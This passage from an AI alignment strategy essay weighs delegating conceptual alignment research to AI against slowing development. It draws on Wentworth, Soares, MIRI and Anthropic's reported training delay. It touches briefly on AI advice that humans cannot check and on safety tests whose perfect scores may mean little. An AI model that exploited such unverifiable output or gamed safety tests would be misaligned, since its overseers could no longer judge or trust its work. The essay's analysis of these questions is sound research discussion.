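In Wentworth's example of the radio leak, an AI could prove that the equipment has zero correlation between the two signals, and a computer could verify every step, but the engineers would not learn from the proof that they should have asked for zero mutual information. People also supplied both the definitions and the question for the computer-checked proof about natural latents.

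Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar divide in software engineering. It forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the forecast fell to tasks that take people hours or days. A team can make good use of a worker who is right half the time if it can tell which attempts succeeded, but a proposed definition of "goal" comes with no test of whether it is right.

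AI can still speed up the search for definitions. Wentworth's test for a good formulation requires researchers to show that whatever fits it also has the other properties people expect. Suppose a researcher needs five weeks to find out whether one such property follows from a candidate definition, and an AI can prove or refute this in a day. The researcher could then reject dozens of candidates in the time that one used to take. Some of the work that Soares calls serial would become much faster, because much of the time between one idea and the next is spent learning that the first one fails.

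People would still have to choose the properties and understand the result. If an AI did twenty years of conceptual research in a month, people might need years to learn the new theory well enough to judge it. That learning is serial too, so adding agents would not shorten it much.

Researchers who favour delegation should therefore spend the next year making alignment problems easier to check. They could turn vague questions into conjectures, or collect flawed alignment arguments to measure how well an AI and its human reviewers find the flaws. They could also identify which conceptual questions have consequences that experiments could test. Much of this is unglamorous foundational work that agent foundations researchers are well qualified to do.

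### Slowing development

If serial work can't finish before the deadline, delaying the deadline may achieve more than hiring researchers. In a January 2024 statement of its mission and strategy, MIRI, which had supported much of the early work on agent foundations, announced that it was putting policy and communication ahead of research. It had become very pessimistic that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. It planned to keep funding some technical research, but doubted that this would succeed unless policy provided more time.

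This was a change from 2022, when Soares thought that the chance to get AI companies to cooperate had passed in about 2015 and that effective global regulation "can't be done". He still supported attempts to prove him wrong, and suggested practising on pandemic preparedness. He also warned that an agreement would only relieve the pressure. Its leaders would still need a way to end the danger before somebody outside the agreement built a dangerous AI, and they would have to tell good plans from bad ones. If they couldn't, like Wentworth's ignorant client, they could waste a pause as easily as they could waste an AI's advice.

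By late 2026 some AI companies supported slowing down. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

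A six-week delay is about half of one per cent of the 20 serial years in the earlier example, so it adds almost no time to develop a theory of minds. The transfer of staff matters more, because a hundred people provide as many working years in one year as five people do in twenty. But the transferred staff are joining projects meant to make the next model safer, and most of that work is probably parallel. Anthropic's interpretability team, whose horizon is 18 months at most, has also moved toward near-term work.

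Amodei also proposed a rule that would combine slowing down with delegating research to AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security researchers may use it as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. Such a rule would give alignment research a small head start with each new model, but only on questions for which the model was useful and trustworthy.

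Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI offers great benefits. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as a theory that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Someone confident that every alignment scheme fails at the same point would expect careful companies to reach that point too, only a little later.

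Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed even the voluntary slowdown that Amodei proposed in September.

The best length for a pause depends on what people would do with it. Researchers iterating on existing models could make good use of a few extra months, but they might run short of new things to learn if no stronger models appeared for years. Theoretical work in which each step depends on the last does need years. A technical researcher who wants to slow development could spend the next year working out what evidence should allow training to resume, since a regulator who can't recognize a solution has no good reason to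 end a pause. They could also become an evaluator with inside access to a company, as Amodei proposes, or help officials understand why a perfect score on a safety test may mean little.

### Evidence that would favour one response

Researchers could test Wentworth's claim about clients by giving people a set of alignment arguments, some sound and some with known fatal flaws, and asking them which to trust. Some participants would be specialists and others capable engineers with little background, and half of each group would have help from an AI. If specialists with AI help did far better than engineers with AI help, that would be a good reason to train more specialists now. If the engineers did almost as well, delegation would look safer. The failed proof about natural latents suggests that the test would be hard even for specialists.

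Delegation would also look more promising if an AI proposed a new definition of "goal" or "agent", and researchers who hadn't seen it arrived at the same one and used it to predict something surprising about a real model. An AI proving another famous theorem would be weaker evidence, because mathematicians have already stated the question. Developers could help by publishing separate automation figures for alignment research, split into work that experiments or proofs can check and work that they can't. If the share of work that Claude leads rises only in the first group, delegation is not reaching the part of the problem that Wentworth and Soares care about most.

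The case for slowing down depends partly on whether other companies follow. A six-week delay gives the world little extra time if competitors use it to catch up, but it could become longer if several leading companies matched it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If Anthropic published its criteria in advance, outsiders could tell whether it had based its decision on the evidence or on the schedule.

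If nothing is close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, funders should give more weight to research that needs ten or twenty years. If AI instead begins to lead most capability research during 2027, while people still can't judge its work on alignment, starting a twenty-year programme will make sense only as a bet that somebody manages to slow development.
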